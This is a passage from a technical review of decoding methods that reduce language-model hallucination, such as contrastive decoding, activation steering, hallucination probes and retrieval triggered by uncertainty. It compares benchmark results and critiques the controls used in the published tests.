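| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Greedy | DoLa | PruneCD |
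|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA: truthful | 88.9% | 79.1% | 92.8% |
| TruthfulQA: informative | 42.0% | 66.5% | 85.2% |
| TriviaQA: correct | 67.0% | 67.3% | 67.5% |
| Natural Questions: correct | 37.0% | 37.3% | 37.6% |
| GSM8K (school maths): correct | 77.2% | 78.2% | 81.4% |

PruneCD beat DoLa on every row, and on TruthfulQA it made the model more truthful and led it to answer far more often. Yu and colleagues had also used a separate part of TruthfulQA to choose the layers. On the two tests of plain factual recall, PruneCD scored about half a point higher than greedy decoding, so its more informative contrast brought out little knowledge that greedy decoding had missed.

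### With and without the document

A document can supply information the model lacks, but the model may not use it. In *Trusting Your Evidence*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2023) gave LLaMA a text saying that Argentina won the football World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022, and asked how many times Argentina had won. The model answered "Two", which was true when its training data was written.

Their remedy, context-aware decoding, runs the same model twice for each token, once with the document $c$ and once without it. Here $x$ is the question and $y_{<t}$ is the answer so far:

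$$y_t \sim \text{softmax}\big[(1+\alpha)\,\text{logit}(y_t \mid c, x, y_{<t}) - \alpha\,\text{logit}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big]$$

The number $\alpha$ controls the strength of the contrast, and setting it to 0 gives ordinary decoding. Wang and colleagues define contrastive decoding in general with a formula of the same form, which takes any pair of stronger and weaker logits.

Suppose the model gives "Two" a probability of 0.5 and "Three" 0.4 with the document, but 0.9 and 0.05 without it. With $\alpha = 1$, each token's weight is the square of its probability with the document, divided by its probability without it. "Two" gets 0.25/0.9 = 0.28 and "Three" gets 0.16/0.05 = 3.2, so "Three" ends up with a probability of 92%. Unlike DoLa's score, this one squares the probability from the stronger prediction, which gives some protection against stray tokens even without a plausibility constraint.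 In the Seattle example, the stray token would get a weight of 0.1 and Olympia 8.

Shi and colleagues measured hallucination in the second sense, text that the source doesn't support. For LLaMA-30B's summaries of news articles, an automatic score of consistency with the article rose from 76.8 to 87.8 on one dataset and from 47.7 to 66.4 on another. The baseline used top-p sampling, so it included some avoidable randomness. Gema and colleagues later found a similar rise for Llama 3 8B Instruct, from 47.6 to 67.2, though the summaries matched human-written ones slightly less closely.

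Context-aware decoding can make a model repeat errors in its source document. The method's largest relative gain was on NQ-Swap, a test whose makers replaced the right answer in each document with a random name. A model scores a point for repeating that name, and context-aware decoding raised LLaMA-30B's score from 9.6% to 37.7%. Measured by faithfulness to the source, the model hallucinated less, but it also stated many more falsehoods about the world.

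The retest by Gema and colleagues allows a direct comparison between sound and altered documents.

| Share of answers matching the document | Ordinary decoding | Context-aware decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, correct document | 69.7% | 69.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, altered document | 60.6% | 74.2% |
| Llama 3 70B, correct document | 71.1% | 71.8% |
| Llama 3 70B, altered document | 76.1% | 84.7% |

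When the document was right, these models used it about as well without the contrast. The older models tested by Shi and colleagues did benefit, with LLaMA-30B improving from 23.8% to 34.0% on unaltered documents. But Flan-T5, whose instruction training included this dataset, got slightly worse.

Context-aware decoding makes most sense when the document is more reliable than the model's memory, as with a recent official record. It does the most damage when a search returns an outdated page. Huang gives the example of a passage with a wrong date. Removing the passage may lower the probability of that date more than that of any other token, in which case the contrast boosts the wrong date most.

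DeCoRe, the method Gema and colleagues were testing, weakens the second prediction less drastically. It keeps the document but switches off the attention heads (small components of each layer) that are best at copying information from the input. It strengthens the contrast when the model is less certain. For Llama 3 8B, DeCoRe raised the score to 70.7% on correct documents and to 66.1% on altered ones, so it helped a little more and harmed less than context-aware decoding.

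### A model trained to hallucinate

The weaker prediction can also come from a model deliberately made prone to false statements. *Alleviating Hallucinations of Large Language Models through Induced Hallucinations* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2023) describes induce-then-contrast decoding (ICD), which subtracts such a model's predictions from those of the original. One way to make the weaker model is to train a copy of the original on thousands of false answers. The copy should still write fluently, so the two models' predictions should differ mostly on facts.

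A model trained on one collection of errors may learn only errors of that kind. DHI (Diverse Hallucination Induction), from Guo, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *DHI*, uses correct answers instead. During training, the second model learns to write everything except the words that carry the answer. The ordinary training loss for a token is $-\log P$. For the answer words, the formula that Guo and colleagues give simplifies to

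$$-\alpha \log P, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

They describe this as pushing the model away from the correct words, but the formula as written only reduces the weight of those words, to a twentieth at the best setting of 0.05. They also stop later words in the sentence from drawing on the answer words, so that the rest of the text stays coherent.

The tests used Llama 2 7B Chat on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA and on FActScore, which measures the share of individual claims in generated biographies that a reference source supports.

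| Method | TruthfulQA, average of three scores | FActScore | Biographies attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 40.1 | 63.8% | 37.5% |
| DoLa | 41.1 | 61.3% | 40.7% |
| ICD | 50.5 | 66.3% | 36.1% |
| DHI | 53.2 | 68.1% | 41.2% |

ICD and DHI did far better than DoLa on the multiple-choice questions, but the gains in written text were only 2.5 and 4.3 points. The contrast seems to help more with ranking given options than with writing. DHI's lead over ICD is also uncertain, because Zhang and colleagues reported an MC1 score of 46.3 for ICD, while Guo and colleagues measured 40.5 for ICD and 41.9 for DHI.

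One setting that Guo and colleagues tried casts doubt on the explanation. With $\alpha$ at 0, which they describe as no penalty on correct words, the TruthfulQA average was already 49.8. By their own account this setting induced no hallucinations, yet it produced about three-quarters of the total gain over greedy decoding.

### What the second prediction costs

| Method | Extra work for each token | Preparation |
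|---|---|---|
| Large and small model | A pass through the small model | Finding a small model with the same vocabulary |
| DoLa | 1–8% more time in the original test, 16% in the test by Yu and colleagues | Choosing a range of layers |
| PruneCD | 6% more time, plus some memory | Testing the model with single layers removed |
| Context-aware decoding | A second pass through the model, without the document | Choosing $\alpha$ |
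| ICD and DHI | A pass through a second model of the same size | Training the second model |

DoLa adds little computation because the early layers' results already exist by the time the last layer finishes. PruneCD needs a second pass, but Yu and colleagues ran it in parallel with the first on the same graphics processor. On a server already busy with many requests, the second pass would probably slow generation by more than 6%. Like PruneCD, context-aware decoding can use one set of model parameters for both passes. ICD and DHI need two full sets of parameters in memory if their two models start from different versions, as in the tests with Llama 2.

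Contrasting only where the model is unsure could save some of this work. In *Thinking by Subtraction*, Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026) apply the contrast only to tokens for which the model's confidence is unusually low compared with the tokens just before them. The weaker prediction comes from the same text with the model's most confident tokens blanked out. This raised the accuracy of Qwen3 models with 4 to 14 billion parameters by about 3 to 5% on competition maths problems. The method still requires storing a second copy of the model's working memory of the text, and the tests don't cover factual questions.

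All of these methods need the logits for the whole vocabulary at every step, and DoLa, PruneCD and DeCoRe also need access to the model's internals. Developers can apply them to models they run themselves, but not to models they use through a service that returns only text.

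## Do the gains of contrastive decoding come from the contrast?

A contrastive method subtracts one prediction from another, but it also bars improbable tokens and can make a model say "yes" more often or refuse less often. Any of these can raise a test score. To find out whether the contrast did, researchers need controls that remove it and keep the other effects. Most tests with such controls involve models that describe images.

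### The image version

A multimodal model joins a language model to an image encoder, a network that turns a picture into tokens the language model can process. These models often mention objects that aren't in the picture, which is hallucination in the sense of a statement the source doesn't support. One suspected cause is that the model relies too heavily on which words usually occur together. For example, "forks" is likely to follow "a table set with plates and" whatever the picture contains.

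Contrastive methods try to subtract that habit. For each token, the same model runs once on the clean input and once on a corrupted input, and the program combines the logits:

$$z(w) = (1+\alpha)\, z_{\text{clean}}(w) - \alpha\, z_{\text{corrupted}}(w)$$

This formula is the same as that of context-aware decoding, with a picture in place of the document. Visual contrastive decoding corrupts the picture with random noise. Instruction contrastive decoding adds a misleading instruction to the prompt instead. Self-introspective decoding keeps only the picture tokens that carry the least weight in the model's early layers. All three also use the plausibility constraint, usually with a fraction of 0.1.

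Researchers mostly test these methods on POPE and CHAIR. POPE consists of yes/no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?", and the right answer to half of them is "yes". The other half name absent objects, which are chosen at random, because they are common, or (in the adversarial version) because they often appear alongside the objects in the picture. CHAIR compares the objects in a caption with a list of what the picture contains. Its main score is the share of captions with at least one invented object.

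### A shift towards "yes"

Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, argue that contrastive decoding's gains on POPE have little to do with hallucination. They compared contrastive methods with greedy decoding on LLaVA-1.5, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They also tested two sham methods without contrast. One appends "Answer Yes if possible" to the question, and the other changes the answer to "yes" whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" are close.

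| LLaVA-1.5 7B | COCO photos, random objects: correct | Answered "yes" | GQA photos, adversarial objects: correct | Answered "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 87.1% | 39.2% | 80.9% | 54.0% |
| Visual contrastive decoding | 88.6% | 46.4% | 78.0% | 63.3% |
| Self-introspective decoding | 87.9% | 42.3% | 79.9% | 57.8% |
| Sham: prompt asks for "yes" | 87.6% | 40.2% | 80.5% | 55.9% |
| Sham: close calls become "yes" | 89.6% | 44.2% | 76.4% | 65.9% |

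The model answered "yes" too rarely on the COCO photos, so any change that made it answer "yes" more often raised its accuracy. Such changes lowered its accuracy on the GQA photos, where it already answered "yes" too often. The sham methods followed this pattern as closely as the real ones did.

Adding noise to the pictures mostly made the model miss objects, although it was meant to make the model invent them. With the noisy COCO pictures alone, the model said "yes" only 28.2% of the time. Contrastive decoding subtracts these predictions, which lean towards "no", and so pushes the final answers towards "yes".

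### What the plausibility constraint does to sampling

Many published gains were measured against random sampling, and the constraint affects those comparisons too. In an example from Yin and colleagues, LLaVA is asked about a phone that isn't in the picture and gives "no" a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%, so plain sampling is wrong 8.8% of the time. With a fraction of 0.1, the constraint bars every token less than a tenth as likely as the top one. The cutoff here is 9.12%, which rules out "yes", so the model always answers "no". On a yes/no question, this happens whenever the less likely answer has a probability below one in eleven.

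On the COCO photos with random objects, sampling gave 83.6% correct answers, the constraint alone 85.4% and visual contrastive decoding 87.8%. The constraint therefore accounts for less than half of the gain here, although Yin and colleagues write that it accounts for nearly all the gains. The rest of the gain is consistent with the shift towards answering "yes". Yin and colleagues' claim does hold for instruction contrastive decoding, whose scores with LLaVA 7B matched those of the constraint alone to the last published digit on two of the three photo collections.

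Captioning is a cleaner test than yes-or-no questions because a model can't favour "yes". In Yin and colleagues' comparison, 21.6% of captions included an invented object with greedy decoding and 25.4% did with visual contrastive decoding. Bendre, Gupta and colleagues ran a larger comparison in July 2026, with three models and 500 pictures (*Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*).

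| Captions with an invented object | LLaVA-1.5 7B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | InternVL3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4% | 31.2% | 33.5% |
| Visual contrastive decoding | 57.2% | 28.8% | 33.5% |
| Self-introspective decoding | 51.8% | 29.6% | 33.2% |
| Sampling with the constraint alone | 53.4% | 23.5% | 29.7% |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0% | 22.8% | 29.4% |

Greedy decoding did best on all three models, and it needs no second run. In five of the six comparisons, adding a contrast to the constraint produced more captions with invented objects than using the constraint alone. The exception is self-introspective decoding with LLaVA. With 500 captions per figure, a gap of two or three points could be due to chance, but the gap of about five points on Qwen2.5-VL is less likely to be. The table leaves out instruction contrastive decoding.

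The constraint moves sampled text towards greedy text, but only modestly at the usual fraction of 0.1. Without the constraint, LLaVA's sampled answers scored 0.34 against its greedy ones, on a scale where 1 means an identical vocabulary. They scored 0.41 at a fraction of 0.1 and 0.97 at a fraction of 1, which leaves almost no choice of token.

### Noise and constants in place of the contrast

Bendre and colleagues also kept the constraint but replaced the contrast with random numbers, which they added to LLaVA's logits at each step. These had the same average and spread as the real adjustments. The share of captions with invented objects fell to 51.4%, compared with 57.2% for the real visual contrast. Noise matched to self-introspective decoding gave 51.5%, compared with 51.8% for the real method. The noise was small, so these results resemble those of the constraint alone. They are strong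 evidence against visual contrastive decoding, which did worse than adjustments containing no information about the picture.

On POPE, Bendre and colleagues measured how each method changed the "yes" margin, the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no". LLaVA answered "yes" incorrectly to about 260 of 9,000 questions and correctly to 3,453. A useful contrast would lower the margin for the incorrect "yes" answers.

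| Method | Wrong "yes" answers pushed further towards "yes" | Average change, wrong "yes" | Average change, right "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual | 96.5% | +3.32 | +3.60 |
| Instruction | 25.7% | −0.17 | −0.06 |
| Self-introspective | 79.7% | +1.61 | +3.11 |

The visual method reinforced nearly every hallucination. The instruction method pushed in the right direction, but it changed the margin by only 0.17. The model's "yes" answers had a median margin of 3.16, so this could reverse almost none of them. The model did contain the information needed for a better correction, since from the eighth layer on, a simple classifier could determine from its internal state whether the object was in the picture.

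As a last control, Bendre and colleagues added the same number to every question's margin. The best number gave 86.9% correct answers, compared with 85.5% for greedy decoding, 85.0% for both the visual and instruction methods, and 85.9% for self-introspective decoding. They chose that number using the same questions they scored, but fitting a single number to 9,000 questions could have raised the score only slightly by chance.

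They conclude that the contrast moves every margin by a similar amount, but their figures suggest a less uniform shift. The visual method changed the margin by an average of +1.23 over all 9,000 questions. Since "yes" answers moved by about +3.6, "no" answers must have moved slightly towards "no" on average. The method mostly increased the margin for "yes" where the model had already answered "yes", whether that answer was right or wrong.

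The layer analysis covers only LLaVA on POPE, and the noise test covers only LLaVA. CHAIR detects only 80 types of object, so it misses any other hallucinated content in a caption. All three models have 7 to 8 billion parameters, and larger models might behave differently.

### Some contrasts may carry a signal

The developers of the three methods don't seem to have published a reply. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) come closest to one in *CONCOR*. They accept that the constraint and the "yes" shift distort the usual scores, but find that some contrasts still favour real objects.

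Their argument starts from the formula. With $d(w) = z_{\text{clean}}(w) - z_{\text{corrupted}}(w)$, the contrast adds $\alpha\, d(w)$ to each token's logit. Probabilities depend only on differences between logits, so the lead of a real object $g$ over an invented one $h$ changes by

$$\alpha\,[\,d(g) - d(h)\,]$$

A method can therefore raise the score of an invented object and still help, as long as it raises the real object's score more.

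Bendre and colleagues also counted how often each method raised or lowered the scores of real and invented objects in captions. The methods usually moved both kinds in the same direction, which they took as a failure. But self-introspective decoding favoured the real objects on all three models. Among the ten top candidates at each step, its average adjustments for real and invented objects were 0.51 and −0.19 on LLaVA, 0.57 and 0.23 on Qwen2.5-VL, and 1.08 and 0.43 on InternVL3. For the visual and instruction methods, the difference between the two averages was below 0.1. The adjustments made by self-introspective decoding seem to carry some information about the picture, though not enough for it to beat greedy decoding on captions.

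Chen and colleagues tested the methods on 2,000 pictures. For each picture, the model chose among five objects. In the main version of the test, one object was real and four were invented. They dropped the constraint and added a fourth method, AvisC, which alters the picture's representation inside the model.

| LLaVA-1.5 7B | Correct | Errors corrected | Errors introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contrast | 71.1% | – | – |
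| Visual | 69.2% | 62 | 100 |
| Instruction | 77.5% | 135 | 8 |
| Self-introspective | 81.5% | 288 | 81 |
| AvisC | 83.1% | 255 | 15 |

The visual method fails here too, but the others can improve accuracy by 6 to 12 points. AvisC improved all four models tested, while instruction contrastive decoding lowered the accuracy of InstructBLIP 13B from 21.8% to 12.8%.

However, Chen and colleagues scored sampled answers, so part of these gains could still come from reduced randomness. If the corrupted prediction gives every option nearly the same logit, then with $\alpha = 1$ the formula doubles the clean logits, which is the same as halving the temperature. Comparison with a greedy baseline would show how much of the gain remains.

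### How far the criticism reaches text

The point about sampling doesn't apply to every text method. DoLa, which subtracts an early layer's prediction from the last layer's, beat greedy decoding on the written answers of TruthfulQA. The constraint alone can't explain that gain, because it never excludes the most probable token, which is the one greedy decoding picks. The point also doesn't apply to multiple-choice tests, which involve no sampling.

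There is good evidence that the contrast itself has an effect in context-aware decoding. When a document contained a random name in place of the right answer, the method made models repeat that name far more often. Neither noise nor a fixed number could favour the one name that appears in the document.

Some gains over greedy decoding also appear in audio. *How Contrastive Decoding Enhances Large Audio Language Models* (2026) compares four contrastive methods with greedy decoding on questions about sound and checks the differences for statistical significance. With the model Audio Flamingo 3, the best method scored 87.6 on one test, against 84.4 for greedy decoding, but it scored 70.4 on another, against 75.8 for greedy decoding. DoLa scored significantly below greedy decoding on several tests, in one case 67.0 against 84.4.

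### DoLa on newer models

In July 2026, Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai retested DoLa on ten models in *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models*, using FACTOR and the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. They reported MC1 (which option ranks first), MC2 (the probability of the true options) and MC3 (based on how many true options outrank the false ones). The table shows six of the models, with ordinary scoring before the arrow and DoLa after it.

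| Model | MC1 | MC2 | MC3 | FACTOR, Wikipedia | FACTOR, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 25.3 → 34.6 | 40.4 → 56.5 | 20.6 → 30.5 | 58.3 → 62.1 | 58.2 → 61.7 |
| LLaMA-33B | 30.4 → 32.0 | 47.1 → 57.7 | 24.6 → 33.0 | 68.3 → 69.0 | 62.5 → 63.5 |
| LLaMA-65B | 30.8 → 33.3 | 46.5 → 58.7 | 24.8 → 32.7 | 72.1 → 70.4 | 62.8 → 63.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 30.8 → 35.1 | 48.0 → 56.3 | 25.6 → 29.9 | 60.6 → 64.6 | 75.9 → 75.9 |
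| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.6 → 35.6 | 49.1 → 57.4 | 26.3 → 30.6 | 63.9 → 67.4 | 75.6 → 75.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 27.1 → 34.3 | 42.6 → 3.0 | 22.0 → 31.1 | 52.4 → 40.4 | 67.7 → 46.5 |

DoLa raised MC1 by about 2 points for the larger LLaMA models, MC2 by 11 to 12 and MC3 by about 8. It rarely changed which answer scored highest, but it changed the other answers' scores a lot.

An earlier retest, *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025), found much smaller gains from DoLa. Of the ten models it tested, from seven families, only LLaMA-7B and Pythia improved clearly on TruthfulQA. Mistral-7B's MC2 score stayed at 48, whereas Sakai and colleagues measured a rise from 48.0 to 56.3 on the same model.

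The scoring rule may explain the difference. Chuang and colleagues left out the final softmax in their multiple-choice tests, and Sakai and colleagues follow their protocol. Da Silva and colleagues restored the softmax and found that, without it, every token gets a positive score, so each extra token raises an answer's total. In TruthfulQA, the true answer is often the longest.

Suppose a false option has 5 tokens and a log-probability of −10, while a true one has 8 tokens and a log-probability of −16. Ordinary scoring ranks the false one higher. In Llama 3.1, the early layer's prediction is often almost flat, and subtracting it then adds about 11.76 to every token's score. The totals become 48.8 for the false option and 78.1 for the true one, which now ranks higher because it is longer. Da Silva and colleagues confirmed the effect without any contrast, raising all three TruthfulQA scores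 just by adding a positive constant to the last layer's logits and leaving out the softmax.

The newer retest gives weak evidence of the same effect. Sakai and colleagues tried three other rules for choosing the early layer. On Llama 3.1 8B, all four rules gave TruthfulQA scores within 0.1 points of one another, as we would expect if the early layers added little more than a constant there. On FACTOR, the scores differed by up to 1.3 points.

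The results for Gemma-2-2B need a different explanation. An MC2 of 3.0 alongside an improved MC1 looks more like a numerical fault in the scoring than a change in which answers the model favors. The falls of 12 and 21 points on FACTOR are harder to dismiss. Da Silva and colleagues found that the larger Gemma 2 9B already gives one token a probability of almost 1 in its early layers. If the smaller model does the same, DoLa subtracts a confident prediction instead of an uncertain one, which can badly distort the ranking.

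The two retests agree on the news part of FACTOR, where DoLa changed the accuracy of Mistral-7B and the Llama 3 models by about a point at most. The gains of 3.5 to 5.1 points on the Wikipedia part are the best remaining evidence for DoLa on these models, but no one has checked them with the softmax restored.

### Controls missing from the text studies

None of the DoLa tests replaced the contrast with random noise of the same average and spread. Chuang and colleagues came closest by contrasting the last layer with a randomly chosen early one. This version scored below ordinary decoding, so the choice of layer mattered in their tests.

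Neither retest covers free-form writing. Da Silva and colleagues left out the version of TruthfulQA in which models write their answers because OpenAI no longer offers the GPT-3 grader it relies on. The original summarisation test of context-aware decoding compared the method only with top-p sampling, not with greedy decoding or the constraint alone.

A noise test would be most useful for refusals. DoLa's largest gain on written answers was with LLaMA-33B, which stopped saying "I have no comment" to about 30 of every 100 questions. Any disturbance of the logits might stop a model from giving a stock phrase like that. Chuang and colleagues also ran DoLa with a repetition penalty, which lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared. "I have no comment" appears in the prompt, so a penalty that covers the prompt would reduce refusals by itself. Running greedy decoding with the same penalty,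 and then with added noise, would show how many of those refusals disappear without a contrast.

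## Can signals inside the model guide what it writes?

Contrastive methods adjust a prediction after the model has computed it, and can miss information in the model's internal state, as in the image tests by Bendre and colleagues. Several other methods therefore use the internal state directly, either to change the next words or to decide when to stop and search.

### Reading a signal and pushing on it

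For every token, each layer of a model produces a list of numbers, its activations. A linear probe is a small classifier that estimates a property from the activations $x$, such as whether a statement is true:

$$p(\text{true}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta \cdot x + b)}}$$

The term $\theta \cdot x$ multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers fit the weights $\theta$ and the constant $b$ on statements with known labels.

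Suppose there are only two activations, 0.5 and −1, with weights of 2 and 1 and $b = 0$. The weighted sum is 0, so the probe's estimate is 50%. The weights also define a direction, (2, 1), and activation steering adds a multiple of it to the activations. Adding half of it, (1, 0.5), changes the activations to 1.5 and −0.5 and raises the estimate to 92%. The later layers compute with the changed activations, which changes the logits.

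The probe's estimate must rise, but the text won't necessarily become more truthful, because activations can correlate with truth without the later layers using that correlation.

### Inference-Time Intervention

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) steered individual attention heads. They ran LLaMA-7B on 5,918 pairs of TruthfulQA questions and answers and trained one probe per head to classify the answers as true or false. Many probes did no better than chance, but the best one classified 83.3% of the held-out pairs correctly, compared with about 56% for always answering "false".

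They kept the 48 heads with the most accurate probes. For each head $h$, the direction $\theta_h$ runs from the average activation for false answers to the average for true ones. At every token, the program replaces the head's activation with

$$x_h + \alpha\, s_h\, \theta_h$$

where $s_h$ is the standard deviation of the activations along that direction and $\alpha$ is the strength. The added numbers never change, so the method costs almost no computation.

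Li and colleagues chose the strength of the shift by trying several values on a small fraction of the questions. As the shift grew stronger, the model said "I have no comment" more often. The share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative answers rose and then fell, and Li and colleagues settled on a strength of 15. In the table, the score before each arrow is without the shift, and the score after it is with the shift. The last column is calculated from the other two.

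| Model | Truthful | Truthful × informative | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 31.6% → 49.1% | 30.5% → 43.5% | 97% → 89% |
| LLaMA-7B, example answers in the prompt | 49.5% → 53.5% | 49.5% → 51.4% | 100% → 96% |
| Alpaca | 32.7% → 66.6% | 32.5% → 65.1% | 99% → 98% |
| Vicuna | 55.6% → 88.6% | 51.5% → 74.0% | 93% → 84% |

These models date from 2023, and gains this large should not be expected today. Alpaca's improvement came almost entirely from giving fewer false answers. Vicuna's false answers fell from 44% to 11%, but its uninformative ones rose from about 7% to 16%. For plain LLaMA-7B, putting example answers in the prompt helped more than steering did. Steering also made the models worse at predicting ordinary web text.

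Li and colleagues ran a control that the DoLa tests lacked, shifting the activations in random directions. The best random shift raised LLaMA-7B's combined score from 30.5% to 31.2%, while the direction their method uses raised it to 42.3% in the same test. Steering along the probe's weights gave 34.8%, so the direction that best separates true from false answers was not the best one for steering.

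There is weaker evidence that the TruthfulQA directions help on other benchmarks. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA, and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. On the first two, the model only had to rank the right answer above one false answer supplied by GPT-4, not produce the answer itself.

A probe only has to assign one of two labels to a finished answer, which is easier than producing the answer, as the search over first tokens by Sok and colleagues showed. This difference also weakens a broader claim by Li and colleagues. They found that probes were 40 percentage points more accurate than the model's own answers, and took the gap as a sign that the model held truths it did not express.

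### Answering or declining

A model that lacks the right answer may still contain a signal that it should decline to answer. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for such a signal in ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Half of their questions were unanswerable, either because nobody knows the answer or because the supplied text doesn't contain it.

They measured each model's leaning just before its first token:

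$$\Delta = \max_{t \in C} z_t - \max_{t \in A} z_t$$

The set $A$ contains 17 tokens that typically open a refusal, such as "Unfortunately" and "Unknown", and $C$ contains all other tokens. A positive margin $\Delta$ means the model will probably answer. The sign of $\Delta$ matched the full response 97.6% of the time.

Attention heads and feed-forward blocks (the other main part of each layer) add their outputs to one running list of numbers, so the margin is approximately the sum of their contributions. To find the important components, Nguyen and colleagues gave each candidate a trainable setting between 0 (off) and 1 (on). They trained these settings to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then added pressure to raise every setting in one run and lower every setting in another. The components whose settings resisted this pressure make up the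 circuit, typically about 5% of the model. Components that favour answering tend to be in earlier layers than those that favour declining.

Next, they multiplied the outputs of the components that favour declining. The table shows the share of unanswerable questions that the models answered anyway.

| Model | Unscaled | 3 times | 10 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 38.0% | 14.7% | 36.8% | 37.9% |
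| Phi-4 mini | 35.1% | 14.4% | 35.1% | 34.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.4% | 17.9% | 19.7% | 22.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 43.3% | 40.9% | 36.1% | 30.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 27.9% | 25.6% | 22.5% | 10.8% |
| Average of all ten | 29.6% | 19.7% | 26.4% | 26.3% |

Tripling the outputs reduced these errors in all ten models, but the models also declined more of the answerable questions, 41.5% instead of 32.0%. With equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, the total error rate fell only from 30.8% to 30.6%. The scaling mostly exchanged one kind of error for another, much as a lower threshold for saying "I don't know" would. Even this small improvement may be overstated. Among the unanswerable questions, Nguyen and colleagues applied the scaling only to those the models had got wrong, so it could not introduce new errors of that kind.

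At 1,000 times, eight of the ten models were back near their original rates. Before each component computes anything, the model rescales the running list by its typical size (its root mean square, or RMS). If $h$ is the scaled component's output and $R$ is everything else in the list, then for a very large $\alpha$

$$\frac{R + \alpha h}{\text{RMS}(R + \alpha h)} \approx \frac{h}{\text{RMS}(h)}$$

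$R$ drops out, which removes most of the information about the question. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the components favouring declining can correct a decision but can't produce a refusal by themselves. The scoring may also contribute, because any first token outside the list of 17 counts as an answer, even if the model produces nonsense under extreme scaling.

The component labels are also rough. In four of the ten models, removing the components that supposedly favour declining made the model decline more often.

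Using the circuit's signals to decide whether to answer worked better than scaling the circuit. A small classifier trained on the components' contributions chose correctly between answering and declining 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the sign of the margin. It also cut wrongly declined questions from 32.0% to 12.7%. On two question sets it was not trained on, the accuracy gain shrank to about 7 points. None of these tests covers wrong answers to answerable questions.

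### How a token's probability grew

The contrast between layers in DoLa uses one early layer for every candidate token. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Improve Decoding Factuality by Token-wise Cross Layer Entropy of Large Language Models*, instead follow each token separately through a set of higher layers. They divide its probability $P_l(w)$ at layer $l$ by the sum of its probabilities over those layers, which gives shares $q_l(w)$, and compute the entropy of the shares:

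$$H(w) = -\sum_l q_l(w) \log q_l(w), \qquad \text{score}(w) = e^{-\lambda H(w)}\, P_{\text{last}}(w)$$

The method needs a minus sign that the published formula omits. With it, the method penalizes tokens whose probability stays flat more than tokens whose probability jumps in the last layers, because a flat probability gives higher entropy.

Suppose Sydney has a probability of 0.40 at each of four layers, while Canberra's rises from 0.01 to 0.02, 0.07 and 0.30. Their entropies are 1.39 and 0.76. With $\lambda = 1$, Sydney's score is 0.10 and Canberra's is 0.14, so Canberra ranks higher. Like DoLa, the method would favour Sydney if Sydney's probability rose late instead.

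The table shows TruthfulQA results for written answers, with greedy decoding before the arrow.

| Model | Truthful | Truthful and informative | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 58.4% → 66.7% | 39.4% → 61.2% | 20.3% → 5.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 70.3% → 76.9% | 51.2% → 74.1% | 26.1% → 5.3% |
| Qwen2 7B | 73.6% → 70.8% | 40.8% → 62.1% | 34.2% → 8.6% |

As with DoLa, much of the gain came from fewer refusals, and Qwen2 gave more false answers than before. One published success is an answer about a carp that swims up a waterfall. Greedy decoding produced "I have no comment", while the new method produced the claim that falling water pressure would probably kill the fish. Wu and colleagues call this answer reasonable and truthful, but the explanation looks invented.

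On the multiple-choice version, no score for Llama 2 7B rose by a full point. Its accuracy on TriviaQA rose from 44.4% to 46.9%, which is better evidence that recall improved. Wu and colleagues did not test whether random disturbances would reduce refusals as much.

### Flagging invented names as they appear

A probe can also monitor the text without changing it. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations. They had models write long answers, then used Claude 4 Sonnet with web search to label each name, date and citation as supported or not. The probes learned to predict these labels from activations in the model's late layers. They score every token as the model writes, with almost no extra computation.

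The AUC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen invented item higher than a randomly chosen supported one, so 0.5 is chance level. On long answers by Llama 3.3 70B, a linear probe reached 0.87, and a version that also fine-tuned small added parts of the model reached 0.90. Semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning varies across sampled answers, reached 0.71. Uncertainty measures did much better on short trivia answers than on long ones, and for Llama 3.1 8B, token entropy (0.94) beat the linear probe (0.92) on the short answers.

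The better probe caught about 72% of the invented items in long answers while wrongly flagging 10% of the supported ones. If 20 of 100 names were invented, it would catch about 14 of them and wrongly flag 8 of the others. The labels also contain errors. In a check with planted mistakes, the labelling procedure found 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged items. Because the probes target invented items, they can also miss a false link between two real people.

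Obeso and colleagues then made the model stop and decline to answer whenever a score passed a threshold. This raised accuracy on the SimpleQA questions that the model still answered, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully also eliminated about half of the correct answers. They consider that loss too large for practical use.

### Pausing to search

Instead of declining, a system can use a sign of doubt as a cue to look something up. FLARE, which Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation*, works one sentence at a time:

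1. The model drafts the next sentence without new documents.
2. If no token's probability falls below a threshold, the program keeps the draft.
3. Otherwise, the program turns the draft into a search query. It either blanks out the uncertain words or asks a question about them.
4. The model rewrites the sentence with the retrieved documents in its input.

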